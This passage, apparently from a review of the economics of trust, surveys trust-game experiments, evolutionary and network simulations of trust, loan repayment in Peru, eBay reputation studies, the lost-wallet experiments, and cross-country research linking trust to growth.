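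Trustees usually kept their agreements. When the investor had sent the agreed amount, 72% of trustees kept a numerical agreement and 85% kept one made after chatting. Many of these agreements required the trustee to return 20 experimental dollars, which were worth $2. People might break their word more often if keeping it cost them hundreds of dollars.

Conversation has a similar effect in public goods games. Ben-Ner and colleagues cite Sally's (1995) review of 130 experimental treatments, in which face-to-face communication increased cooperation more than anything else did. They also cite an experiment by Bochet and colleagues in which exchanging numbers had little effect on average contributions.

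### Threatening a fine

The $6 fine in James's contract was enough to make a self-interested trustee honest. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, tested a smaller fine with students at the University of Bonn. The students played the investment game with 10 units each and a multiplier of 3, and the investor also told the trustee how much to return. In one version of the game, investors could threaten to fine the trustee 4 units for returning less than that amount. They had to decide in advance whether to make the threat, and the trustee knew what they had decided.

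A self-interested trustee would return up to 4 units to avoid the fine. A self-interested investor who expected this would send only 1 or 2 units, because sending more would not increase the amount returned, and the pair would end with at most 24 units. The fine would have to be at least 11 units to make a self-interested trustee return 11 of the 30 units that a full investment produces.

| | Pairs | Sent | Returned | Investor ends with | Trustee ends with | Total |
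|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine available | 24 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 11.3 | 21.8 | 33.1 |
| Investor threatened a fine | 30 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 31.6 |
| Investor could have threatened a fine but did not | 15 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 23.5 | 37.3 |

Trustees returned the least when the investor threatened them and the most when the investor could have made a threat but chose not to. Investors who made no threat had also sent more, which may have encouraged trustees to return more. Fehr and Rockenbach found that the threat lowered returns by 4.56 units after controlling for the amounts sent and demanded. This is fairly strong evidence that the threat itself mattered, because the trustees knew nothing else about their investor.

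Unlike lower returns, fines reduce the pair's total, because the investor does not receive the money. When investors threatened a fine, the amounts they sent would have given the average pair about 33.6 units, but about half of the trustees paid the fine, which lowered that average by 2 units.

Giving investors the option to threaten a fine made little difference to total wealth. The 45 pairs with the option averaged 33.5 units, compared with 33.1 for pairs without it. Investors who threatened a fine ended with less than those who had the option but did not use it.

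Threatening a fine lowered returns much more when investors made large demands. Returning two thirds of the tripled money gave both players the same amount. When investors demanded more than that, trustees returned 60% of the money they had received if there was no threat, but only 22% if there was, and 46% of the threatened trustees returned nothing. For smaller demands, the threat lowered returns from 43% to 35%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

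Investors may not have realised that threats backfire. To test this, Fehr and Rockenbach showed 50 new investors how trustees had responded to threats in the first experiment. Thirty-four of them still chose to threaten, about the same proportion as before. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that investors wanted to punish cheats even at a cost to themselves.

### When courts enforce only some contracts

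In *More Order with Less Law*, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) studied how the chance that a court will enforce a contract affects whether people keep it. They found that people kept contracts when that chance was high or low, but not when it was in between.

A variant of the binary game shows how this can happen. Suppose the payoffs are (5, 5) for no trust, (10, 10) for trust honoured and (0, 20) for trust abused. A court makes any trustee it catches cheating pay the investor $12.

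- If the court catches fewer than 42% of cheats, an investor who expects to be cheated refuses to trust. Only trustees who seem honest get any business, so honesty is valuable.
- If it catches between 42% and 83%, the investor trusts anyone, because the expected compensation is more than $5. Cheating still pays for the trustee, so dishonest trustees do better than honest ones.
- If it catches more than 83%, cheating no longer pays, and even a self-interested trustee honours trust.

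In this example, the in-between range of enforcement is bad for honesty but good for total wealth, because the investor always trusts and the pair has $20 whether or not the trustee cheats. Under weak enforcement, trustees may be more honest, but pairs lose wealth whenever an investor refuses to trust. If cheating destroyed wealth, as in the medicine example, the in-between range could be worse than weak enforcement for both honesty and total wealth.

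Stronger enforcement may also help more where people already believe that others are trustworthy. In *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) conclude that such trust and enforcement each raise the gains from trade more when the other is strong.

Trustees can also create a penalty for themselves. A seller who offers a guarantee loses money by cheating, and the buyer gets some compensation. Raub and colleagues note that such arrangements can support trade when the gain from cheating once is too large for the prospect of future business to deter it. If the trustee in the game tree could gain $50 instead of $15 by abusing trust, the chance of another round would have to be at least 89% for honesty to be more profitable.

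### Punishment in public goods games

Penalties have worked better in public goods games, where group members can punish those who contribute little. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) combined 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies. In a typical study, each member of a group of four started with 10 units, and contributions to the group were multiplied by 1.5. After seeing what everyone had given, a member could pay 1 unit to take 3 units from someone else.

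The option to punish raised contributions in most societies, and raised them more where people trust each other more. In one set of studies, it raised contributions by 2.14 standard deviations in an Australian sample and 1.12 in a Danish one, but had no clear effect in samples from Greece and Saudi Arabia. In some societies, people also punish group members who contribute more than they do.

Higher contributions do not always increase total wealth, because punishment destroys money. Each punishment costs the group 4 units, and each unit contributed adds only half a unit to the total, so a punishment must raise contributions by 8 units for the group to break even.

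Fehr and Rockenbach think that punishment works better in public goods games because people regard punishing a free-rider as legitimate. The punisher pays for it, and the whole group benefits from higher contributions. In their trust game, the investor paid nothing to threaten the trustee and kept whatever the trustee returned, so the trustee could easily see the threat as greedy.

Other differences between the games could also explain the results. The trustees in Fehr and Rockenbach's experiment played once and faced a threat before they had done anything wrong. Members of public goods groups usually played about ten rounds and punished each other only after seeing everyone's contributions, so those punished could contribute more in the next round.

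## Evolutionary models and simulations

Experiments show that many people trust strangers and repay trust, but they don't explain how these habits could survive competition with selfish ones. Evolutionary game theorists study this question with models in which nobody reasons about the game. Each player follows a preset strategy, such as "always send the money" or "always keep it". After playing and collecting their earnings, some players switch strategies, and they are more likely to copy high earners than low earners. After many rounds, the modeller checks which strategies remain.

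Copying in these models can represent people imitating successful neighbours or, if the payoffs are numbers of offspring, genetic inheritance. In both cases, players don't reason backwards from the last move, so researchers can use the models to test whether the no-trust outcome depends on such reasoning.

### Why trust dies out

In a simple evolutionary model, a large population of investors and another of trustees are paired at random in each round. Each investor has $10 and sends all or none of it, and any money sent is tripled. Trustees start with nothing. Honest trustees return half of the $30, and the others keep everything. Players copy only members of their own population.

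Let p be the share of investors who send their money and q the share of trustees who are honest. Sending earns 15q dollars on average, and not sending earns $10. An honest trustee earns 15p on average and a dishonest one 30p. With these payoffs, the standard equations for copying, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-role reciprocity in evolutionary trust game on square lattices*, apply to the trust game, become

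rate of change of p = p(1 − p) × (15q − 10)

rate of change of q = −q(1 − q) × 15p

The factors p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) appear because copying changes nothing when everyone already behaves alike. In the first equation, trust spreads only while more than two thirds of trustees are honest. The right-hand side of the second equation is never positive, so honesty declines as long as anyone sends money. Even if 90% of trustees are honest at the start, their share eventually falls below two thirds, and trust then collapses.

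Some trustees can remain honest even after investors stop sending money. Dishonest trustees earn 15p more than honest ones, and this advantage shrinks as fewer investors send money. Once nobody does, both kinds of trustee earn nothing and have no reason to copy one another. The two equations imply that (1 − p)³ × q² × (1 − q) stays constant, which determines how many trustees are still honest at the end. If half of investors send money and half of trustees are honest at the start, 13% of trustees are still honest at the end. If 90% of investors send money and 80% of trustees are honest at the start, only 1% are still honest at the end, because dishonest trustees have longer to profit from trusting investors.

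The surviving honest trustees create no wealth. In the first example, the average pair's total wealth falls from $20 to the investor's original $10. In a finite population, the share of honest trustees then changes by chance as players copy others who earn the same, a process called neutral drift, until one type replaces the other. If the honest share happened to drift above two thirds and a few investors tried sending money, trust would spread for a while, and then cheating would spread.

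### Simulations on networks

Kumar and colleagues simulated a population of 500 players who each had a strategy for both roles. For example, a player might trust as investor but keep everything as trustee. At each step, two randomly chosen players each played four games, and one then decided whether to copy the other's strategy. If the investor's starting money counts as 1, a player had a 73% chance of copying someone who had earned 0.1 more and a 27% chance of copying someone who had earned 0.1 less.

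When investors could send everything and honest trustees returned half, trust disappeared after about 40 rounds. The average player had one chance to switch strategies in each round. About 85% of the population ended up neither trusting nor repaying, and the other 15% would have repaid if anyone had trusted them. Trust died out whatever amount investors could send and whatever share honest trustees returned. Honesty survived in about half of the population when honest trustees returned very little, and in less of it when they returned a larger share.

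In that simulation, any player could meet any other. Kumar and colleagues also placed players on square, triangular and hexagonal grids and on random networks, where they met and copied only their neighbours. Trust still died out, and the final share of honest players rose by only about 5 percentage points on the grids.

The exception was the scale-free network, in which a few players, called hubs, have far more connections than everyone else. Trust survived there only when players compared their total earnings instead of their average earnings per game. The table gives approximate results.

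| Network, amount sent, share returned | Trust and repay | Trust but cheat | Do not trust, would repay | Do not trust, would cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network, 100% sent, 50% returned | 0% | 0% | 15% | 85% |
| Scale-free, 10% sent, 80% returned | 2% | 45% | 5% | 45% |
| Scale-free, 10% sent, 30% returned | 15% | 20% | 25% | under 40% |

A hub has high total earnings because it plays many games, so its neighbours copy it even if its strategy is poor. This may be why trust survived only when investors risked little. The trust that survived also created little wealth. When 47% of players send a tenth of their money, the population gains less than 5% of what it would gain if everyone sent everything.

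### Why clusters protect cooperators but not honest trustees

Networks often help cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of $15, $10, $5 and $0, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns $10 a game, and a defector surrounded by defectors earns $5. Defectors do better in a mixed population because they meet many cooperators they can exploit. On a network where players meet only their neighbours, cooperators can form clusters and earn most of their money from one another.

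Kumar and colleagues think this fails in the trust game probably because its two roles differ. The payoffs suggest a more specific reason. Suppose neighbours play each other once in each role, with the $10 stakes above. In a cluster where everyone trusts and repays, a player earns $15 in each role. In a cluster where everyone trusts and cheats, a player earns nothing as investor and $30 as trustee. The total is $30 either way, because the trustee's return only moves money between the players. Honest players therefore gain nothing by clustering, and at the edge of their cluster they lose money to cheats.

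Clustering could still protect trust itself, since players who trust and cheat earn $30 from each neighbour, while players who neither trust nor repay earn only $10. But the benefit may be too small for trust to spread. Wang (2023), in *Evolution of trust in structured populations*, cites a rule that, on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, cooperation spreads if its benefit to the other player, divided by its cost, exceeds that number. On a square grid everyone has four neighbours, so the ratio must exceed 4. Sending $10 to a cheat gives the cheat $30, a ratio of 3, and returning $15 has a ratio of 1. The rule is only a rough guide because it assumes a different way of copying from the one Kumar and colleagues used.

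The result also depends on letting each player have both roles. Wang and colleagues objected that a player who copies a neighbour's behaviour as investor has no obvious reason to also copy that neighbour's behaviour as trustee. They arranged investors and trustees like the black and white squares of a chessboard. Each player played against the four adjacent players, who had the other role, and copied only diagonal neighbours, who had the same role.

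On this board, trust survived if honest trustees returned slightly more than investors had sent. When investors sent everything and the multiplier was 3, trust was most common if honest trustees returned 36% of the tripled amount, which turns an investor's $10 into $10.80. Trust also survived at 40% but died out at 20% and 60%.

Trust spreads into a region without it in two stages. First, investors send money to honest trustees near the border but not to dishonest trustees on the other side, so the dishonest trustees copy the honest ones. Investors there then see trusting neighbours making a profit and copy them. Trust doesn't spread this way if honest trustees return 20%, because trusting investors lose money, or 60%, because honest trustees keep too little for others to copy them. Within the trusting region, dishonest trustees still earn more than honest ones, so neither type takes over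 completely.

Wang and colleagues also used far larger populations than Kumar and colleagues, with at least 90,000 players in the main simulations. In a small population, a strategy can die out by chance before it forms clusters, so the separate roles may not explain the whole difference.

Real trustees return 30% to 40% of the tripled money on average, close to the share that worked best in the board simulation. This match is weak evidence about where people's habits came from, because anything that keeps investors willing to invest would push returns towards a third.

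### Information about trustees

Trustees who cheat receive less money if some investors know how they behave. Suppose informed investors send $10 only to trustees who will return at least $10, while uninformed investors always send it, and the $10 is tripled to $30. A trustee who returns $10 keeps $20 from every investor. One who returns nothing keeps $30, but only from the uninformed. If more than a third of investors are informed, cheating earns less than honesty and dies out. Uninformed investors then lose nothing by trusting.

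Manapat, Nowak and Rand (2013), in *Information, irrationality, and the evolution of trust*, found that trust and trustworthiness can evolve when investors sometimes know about trustees in advance and trustees compete for investors. These habits then extend to anonymous encounters, where honesty does not benefit the trustee. According to Prosocial World's *The Evolution of Trust* (2013), written by one of the three researchers, this could be why people trust and repay in anonymous experiments.

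If information is scarcer, trust rises and falls in cycles. Dishonest trustees spread until uninformed investors stop sending money. The remaining investors are informed and deal only with honest trustees, so honesty spreads again. Uninformed investors then start to trust, and dishonest trustees return. Manapat and colleagues found such cycles in their model, with trustworthiness rising before trust. Averaged over a long period, the population could look like a stable mix of honest and dishonest people even though it keeps changing.

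In their version of the game, a dishonest trustee lowers total wealth because the experimenter multiplies only the money that the trustee returns. If the investor sends $1 and the multiplier is 3, the pair ends with $1 if the trustee keeps it all and $2 if the trustee returns half. The pair therefore misses much of the possible gain when the trustee returns only enough to keep informed investors interested. Manapat and colleagues found that competition between trustees in small groups can bring the split arbitrarily close to equal.

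Manapat and Rand (2012), in *Delayed and Inconsistent Information and the Evolution of Trust*, found that trust could evolve even when investors' information was out of date or unreliable. McNamara, Stephens and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, modelled players who could pay to monitor how cooperative others were. Monitoring kept both trustworthy and untrustworthy players in the population, and this variation made monitoring worth paying for. If everyone were trustworthy, monitoring would be a waste of money, and players who didn't monitor would be easy to cheat.

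Tarnita (2015), in *Fairness and trust in structured populations*, found that placing players on a network favoured more trusting and trustworthy strategies but did not change the winning strategy. Combining the network with reputation promoted trustworthiness more than their separate effects would suggest.

### Investors who learn faster than trustees

Trust can also evolve without information or networks if investors and trustees differ in how sensitive they are to payoffs. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (Lim, 2020) modelled separate populations of investors and trustees, with a multiplier of 3 and 11 levels each of trust and trustworthiness. Players occasionally switched to a random strategy. When each population had 50 players and both were equally sensitive to payoffs, the most common result was little trust and no trustworthiness.

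Lim then made investors much more likely than trustees to copy high earners. The most common state became full trust with nearly full trustworthiness, though on average both settled at middling levels. Trustees in this model barely respond to payoffs, so some become honest by chance, not because honesty earns more, and stay that way for a while. Investors quickly notice and start sending money. Suppliers who rarely change their business practices might behave similarly if their customers switch quickly.

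Lim also found more trust and trustworthiness when there were many more investors than trustees. Chance matters more in a small population, so having few trustees has much the same effect as making them less sensitive to payoffs. A pair's total wealth depends on how much the investor sends, so a population that spends much of its time in the state of full trust achieves much of the possible gain.

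### Trust games with many players

Often several investors entrust money to several trustees, as when savers buy into a fund with several managers. Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki (2015), in *The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics*, modeled this as a game in which each player chooses to be an investor, an honest trustee or a dishonest one. All investors pay the same amount into a pool, and the trustees divide it equally. An honest trustee pays the investors R1 times the share received and earns the same amount. A dishonest trustee pays them nothing and earns R2 times the share. R1 is above 1, and R2 is between R1 and 2 × R1.

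Suppose eight investors pay in $10 each, there are two trustees, R1 is 1.5 and R2 is 2. Each trustee receives $40.

| Trustees | Each investor's gain | Honest trustee earns | Dishonest trustee earns | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | $5.00 | $60 | – | $160 |
| One honest | −$2.50 | $60 | $80 | $120 |
| Both dishonest | −$10.00 | – | $80 | $80 |

In the game designed by Abbass and colleagues, trustees' dishonesty lowers total wealth. They wanted this feature because total wealth depends only on the investor in two common two-player games they discuss. They do not consider such games complete social dilemmas, although Raub and colleagues' definition includes them.

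The population's total gain is largest when one player is an honest trustee and everyone else is an investor, which gives $180 with ten players. But if the population starts with even a few dishonest trustees, they out-earn everyone else and investors copy them until no investors are left and the total gain is zero. Some trustees remain honest, and more do so if R1 and R2 are low, because investors then disappear sooner.

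Without dishonest trustees, investors and honest trustees coexist, but the population still does not reach its maximum total wealth. When honest trustees are rare, they earn more than investors, so investors copy them until both earn the same. If R1 is 6, this happens when 45% of players invest, and a large population then produces only about 45% of the largest possible total.

Lim and Masuda object that investors in this game cannot refuse to invest, and that investors can become trustees by copying them. They argue that a population of fund managers without any savers is unrealistic. Masuda and Nakamura similarly note that most people in online markets either mainly buy or mainly sell. In Lim and Masuda's own version, players have fixed roles and investors can keep their money. Investors then survive but learn not to invest, so the total gain is still zero.

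The pool resembles the common fund in a public goods game, but only the trustees receive shares of it, and investors depend on them for any return. Cooperation can evolve in a public goods game if each extra contribution is worth more or less than the last one, because contributing can then benefit the contributor. Lim and Masuda found that this does not allow trust to evolve in the trust game. If the pool grows faster than the number of investors, trustees have more to share, but they also gain more by keeping the investors' money.

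They also tested rewards for honest trustees, funded by fees on all the players in a role. In an example with five investors and five trustees, the investor and an honest trustee each gain 0.6 per unit invested, while a dishonest trustee gains 1 and the investor loses 1. A reward slightly above 0.4 makes honesty more profitable than dishonesty, and all investors end up trusting and all trustees repaying. If the scheme collects 20% more in fees than it pays out, the average player gains about 0.56, compared with zero without the reward. The scheme would stop being worthwhile if it had to collect four times what it paid out.

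Rewarding investors instead is usually a poor use of money. A large enough reward makes them invest regardless of what trustees do, but trustees then keep everything. In this example, the trustee's gain only cancels the investor's loss.

In *To Be a Truster or Not to Be* (Lim and Masuda, 2024), every player takes both roles, and players copy one another according to their average earnings. If any player can meet any other, trust still dies out and the average gain is zero. On networks of 1,024 players, trust and honesty can survive together if honest trade is productive enough, even when the network is a square grid.

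This fits the explanation of why honesty failed in Kumar and colleagues' simulations. In Lim and Masuda's game, repaying creates wealth instead of only moving it. If each player gains 0.8 from honest trade, an honest trustee gives up 0.2 and makes the investor 1.8 better off, so honest players do benefit from honest neighbours.

When each extra investor added more value than the last, trust spread more easily on the grid but less easily on networks with hubs. On hub networks, far more honest trusters remained at the end if the best-connected players started as honest trusters. This suggests that a single intervention could promote trust, but the modeller has to know who the hubs are.

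Recent work has also replaced copying with learning from experience. *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game with Q-learning* (2026) uses Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the reward from each action based on its own past rewards.

### From a possible explanation to the true one

Trust can survive in a model when information about trustees is available, when players on a grid have separate roles, when trustees learn slowly, or when honesty is rewarded. Any one of these conditions is enough to produce trust in a model, but people may have come to trust in another way. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, propose another mechanism, commitment, which requires neither networks nor repeated play. A person committed to repaying even when cheating would earn more can attract trust that a calculating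 person cannot.

These explanations could all be partly true. The result that selfish trustees destroy trust is more robust, since it appears in every model here in which players mix freely and no other mechanism is added. All of these models assume that people copy or learn whatever earns the most money. They would have to explain why some investors in the experiments of Dunning and colleagues trusted a stranger because they felt obliged to.

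We can tell the explanations apart by testing predictions on which they differ. If information keeps people honest, trustworthiness should fall when buyers lose access to sellers' records, and it should recover before trust does in a market with too little information. If trustees are honest only because they are slow to learn which choice earns them the most, better records should matter less, and honesty should decline as trustees gain experience of cheating.

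## Evidence from outside the laboratory

A borrower is in the trustee's position, and lenders keep records of who repays. Karlan (2005), in *Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions*, used such records to test whether the trust game predicts honesty in real life. The players were members of FINCA, a nonprofit in Ayacucho, Peru, that lends to groups of 30 poor women so they can expand their small businesses. Each woman has her own loan, but the whole group is responsible for all the loans, and nobody can borrow again until everyone has repaid. A woman who defaults therefore costs the others money and delays their next loans.

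### Trust games and loan repayment in Peru

Karlan formed 397 pairs. Each player received three coins, worth roughly half a day's income, and the experimenter doubled whatever the investor sent. Unlike in most laboratory games, the players knew who their partners were, and about three quarters of the pairs belonged to the same lending group.

Investors sent 46% of their coins on average, close to the half typical in laboratories. Trustees returned 43% of what they received, more than the usual 30% to 40%. But with a multiplier of 2, an investor needs half back to break even, so investors lost about 14% of what they sent.

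A year later, Karlan compared these choices with the players' loan and savings records. The estimates in the table control for characteristics such as age, schooling and social ties.

| Difference in the game | Chance of leaving FINCA over default or discipline | Voluntary savings, relative to the average member's |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee returned 50% instead of 25% | 6.1 points lower | 21% higher |
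| Investor sent everything instead of nothing | 14.5 points higher | 70% lower |

About a quarter of members left because of default or discipline that year, so a difference of 6 percentage points is substantial. Trustees who returned 50% instead of 25% were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to default. Investors who sent more did not default on significantly larger amounts, although they were more likely to leave.

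The investors who sent the most saved the least, which casts doubt on the amount sent as a measure of trust. FINCA members lend their savings to one another, so members who deposit money depend on the others to repay. More trusting members should therefore have saved more.

Karlan concludes that sending money partly reflects a taste for gambling. Investors often said "Voy a jugar" ("I am going to play") as they handed over their coins, and members who had more savings than debt sent about 10 percentage points less than others. Investors also sent 9 points more to partners who lived within a ten-minute walk and 20 points more to those who attended the same small church. The amount sent seems to reflect trust, appetite for risk, and perhaps generosity, since a woman who gives money away easily may also find it hard to save.

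McAuliffe and colleagues found a similar split among American students. In both studies, the trustee's decision was more closely related to players' lives outside the game than the investor's was.

Trustees in Peru may have returned money because they feared the consequences of keeping it. Those who lived farther from the rest of their group returned less, as one would expect if they had less to fear from their neighbours. To test this, Karlan checked whether returning money predicted repayment better when the partner belonged to the trustee's own lending group. It did not, which suggests that the game measured something about the person, but the estimates are imprecise, so a sizeable difference could have gone unnoticed. The test also leaves out the 90 trustees who received nothing, and these may have included some of the least trusted members.

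The same women also played a public goods game, but their choices in it did not predict repayment. Each woman received one coin and could keep it or give it back. If at least 80% of the group gave theirs back, everyone received two coins. Keeping the coin is not a dominant strategy in this game, because a player whose coin decides whether the group reaches 80% earns more by giving it back. The result may therefore not apply to the standard public goods game, where keeping is dominant.

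### What a good record is worth online

Online marketplaces, where buyers usually pay first, offer better evidence than loan records of how much wealth a market loses when buyers fear being cheated. Loan records can show that people who are honest in a game tend to be honest borrowers, but not how large that loss is.

*Trust and Reputation in the Digital World* (2017), a set of lecture slides on rating systems, models an online sale with payoffs to the buyer and seller of (0, 0) for no trade, (3, 3) for an honest sale and (−5, 5) for a dishonest one. The buyer needs a 62.5% chance that the seller is honest to break even on average, and cheating reduces their combined gain from 6 to 0.

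Diekmann, Jann and colleagues (2014), in *Reputation Formation and the Evolution of Cooperation in Anonymous Online Markets*, studied 14,627 auctions of mobile phones and 339,517 auctions of DVDs. Sellers with better ratings sold more and got higher prices. The ratings may not be the cause, because well-rated sellers may also take better photographs, answer questions faster or stock better goods. Jolivet, Jullien and Postel-Vinay (2014), in *Reputation and Prices on the e-Market*, allowed for such unobserved differences between sellers on a large French site and still found that reputation strongly affected prices.

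Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) ran an experiment in *The value of reputation on eBay*. One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an established eBay dealer in vintage postcards. He prepared matched pairs of lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his usual name and which to sell under a new seller name. Buyers were willing to pay more for the established seller's lots, by an average of 8.1% of the selling price.

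On a $15 item, that premium is about $1.20. Suppose a seller who takes the $15 and ships nothing loses the premium on all later sales. The seller keeps goods worth at most $15, so 13 later sales at the higher price would be enough to make honesty more profitable. A dealer like Swanson would make that many sales quickly, but someone clearing out an attic might not.

New sellers have less to lose from negative ratings. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues found that one or two negative ratings did not change what buyers would pay a new seller, possibly because buyers were already wary of newcomers. In the auctions that Diekmann and colleagues studied, by contrast, negative ratings moved prices far more than positive ones did. Sellers can also register again under another name, with a clean record.

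Earlier estimates vary even more. Resnick and colleagues review 15 studies of eBay, most of which found that good ratings help sellers. In one, golf-club sellers with more than 675 positive ratings earned a premium of $45.76, more than 10% of the average price. In another, a third negative rating cut the price of a collectible coin by 11%, but positive ratings had no effect.

The premium only moves money between buyer and seller, like a trustee's return in the investment game. If a newcomer has to accept $13.80 for a $15 item, the seller loses $1.20 and the buyer saves $1.20. Wealth is lost when a wary buyer walks away from an honest seller, or when a seller sends goods that are worth less to the buyer than they cost to supply.

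*Reputation and Regulations* comes closer to measuring that loss. After eBay added a buyer protection programme to its ratings and badges, sellers provided better quality, more of the low-quality sellers left, and the premium for having a reputation badge fell. The study estimates that the programme raised total welfare, the combined benefit to buyers and sellers, by 2.9%. The loss from mistrust without any safeguards would probably be larger, because eBay's ratings had already solved some of the problem.

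Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied a change that made eBay's ratings more accurate. They found that it worked mainly by making existing sellers behave better, with no rise in the number who left. Sellers with poor ratings before the change usually improved but still did worse than others. This fits the laboratory finding that trustees repay more when strangers can see their records.

A small premium for well-rated sellers may therefore mean that buyers ignore the ratings, or that the ratings have already driven out most of the cheats, so buyers have little reason to pay extra for a good record. *Reputation effects in peer-to-peer online markets* (2023), a doctoral thesis from Utrecht University, argues for the second explanation. Price data alone cannot show which is right, and neither can comparing good and bad sellers on a site where everyone has a rating.

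Ratings help even where no court would enforce a sale. According to *Trust and Reputation in the Digital World*, drug dealers with better reputations on the illegal site Silk Road sold more often and at higher prices. Reputation alone was not a sufficient safeguard, and such markets also used escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive.

Ratings are less useful when buyers can't judge what they have bought. In an experiment described in the same slides, a student visited 180 dentists in the canton of Zurich. Four other dentists had independently examined the student and found that no treatment was necessary, but 28% of those visited recommended between one and six fillings, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs. Accepting would reduce total wealth, as in the medicine example, because the patient would lose the money and some healthy tooth, while the dentist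 would gain only the fee minus the cost of the work. A patient who didn't know the fillings were unnecessary might well give the dentist a high rating.

### Lost wallets

The experiments described so far involved people who had agreed to play or trade. In *Civic Honesty around the Globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) tested people who did not know they were in an experiment. They handed in more than 17,000 wallets at public and private institutions in 355 cities across 40 countries and recorded whether the person who received each wallet contacted its owner.

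A self-interested person should be more tempted to keep a fuller wallet. The University of Michigan, where Cohn works, reports that 40% of people contacted the owner when the wallet held no money and 51% when it held about $13. Money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries. The rate reached 72% for wallets with a larger sum, but the researchers tried that sum in only three countries, so it is not directly comparable with the other two rates.

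According to the University of Zurich, academic economists and members of the public wrongly predicted that people would return fuller wallets less often. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's investors were similarly pessimistic about trustees.

Cohn and colleagues attribute the result to concern for the owner and to people's reluctance to see themselves as thieves, which grows with the amount of money. A variation of the experiment in some of the countries supports the first explanation. According to PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets*, people contacted the owner more often when the wallet contained a key, which is useful only to the owner.

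The wallet also differs from the investment game because it contains a key. Keeping cash only moves it from the owner to the finder, but a key is valuable only to its owner, so keeping it destroys wealth.

A bigger difference is that nobody had chosen to trust the finder. The owner had lost the wallet, so the finder had no kindness to repay, and the money had not been multiplied on the way. The experiment is therefore closer to Cox's passive-investor game, in which trustees could return money that nobody had chosen to send, and gave up only 12% of it. But the wallet's contents clearly belonged to someone else, whereas players in a laboratory may regard money from the experimenter as theirs to keep. Honesty in ordinary trade may be closer to the wallet case, because a seller who takes payment and ships nothing has plainly stolen the money.

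The setting could also have made people look more honest than they are. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, points out that the person who handed in the wallet had apparently chosen not to keep it, which may have prompted the recipient to do the same. Recipients were also at work, where a manager or colleague might have noticed if they kept the wallet. In addition, contacting the owner is not the same as returning the money.

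### Trust and growth across countries

If fear of cheating stops individual trades, it should also make whole countries poorer. Economists have tested this with a survey question that asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful. In *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?*, Knack and Keefer (1997) compared 29 market economies and found that where the share of people who said most people can be trusted was 10 percentage points higher, annual growth in income per person was about 0.8 points higher. A country that grew that much faster for 25 years would end up about a fifth richer.

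In *Trust and Growth*, Zak and Knack (2001) found that, across 41 countries, economic growth was nearly one percentage point higher for every 15-percentage-point increase in the share of people who said most people can be trusted.

The figures are large, but it is hard to tell what causes what. Prosperity may make people more trusting, since being cheated hurts less when people have money to spare. Knack and Keefer measured growth from 1980 to 1992 and had to take some countries' survey answers from around 1990, when much of that growth had already happened.

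Good institutions could also raise both trust and growth. Knack and Keefer found more trust in countries that restrain their rulers and have more equal incomes. Honest courts give people reason to trust one another, and they also protect investors who don't. Bartling and colleagues found in the laboratory that trust and enforcement reinforce each other. If the same is true of whole countries, a comparison of 30 or 40 countries can hardly separate their effects.

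It is also unclear what the survey question measures. In Peru, Karlan asked it together with two similar questions about whether people are fair and helpful. Members who answered more positively were less likely to default and returned slightly more as trustees, but they did not send more as investors or save significantly more. Karlan cites an American experiment by Glaeser and colleagues (2000) in which people who said they trusted others were likewise more trustworthy but did not send more money.

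People may assume that others behave as they do, so a country where many say that others can be trusted may simply be one where many people are trustworthy. This would still fit the theory, because investors have good reason to hand over money where trustees usually repay. But the studies would then be measuring honesty more than willingness to take a risk on strangers, and persuading people to be more trusting might not make a country richer.

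Algan and Cahuc (2010), in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, tried to isolate the effect of trust on economic growth by studying Americans descended from immigrants. Descendants of people who emigrated before 1900 inherit some of the trust that was common in the old country then, while descendants of later emigrants inherit some of the trust of a later time. Algan and Cahuc could therefore estimate how trust had changed within each country over the twentieth century, including long before anyone ran surveys there, and they found that trust had a sizeable effect on growth.

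Comparing a country with its own past rules out factors that stay constant, such as geography, but not changes that raise both trust and growth at about the same time, such as a reform that makes the courts fairer. The method also assumes that emigrants resembled the people who stayed behind, but those willing to cross an ocean and start again among strangers may have been unusually trusting.
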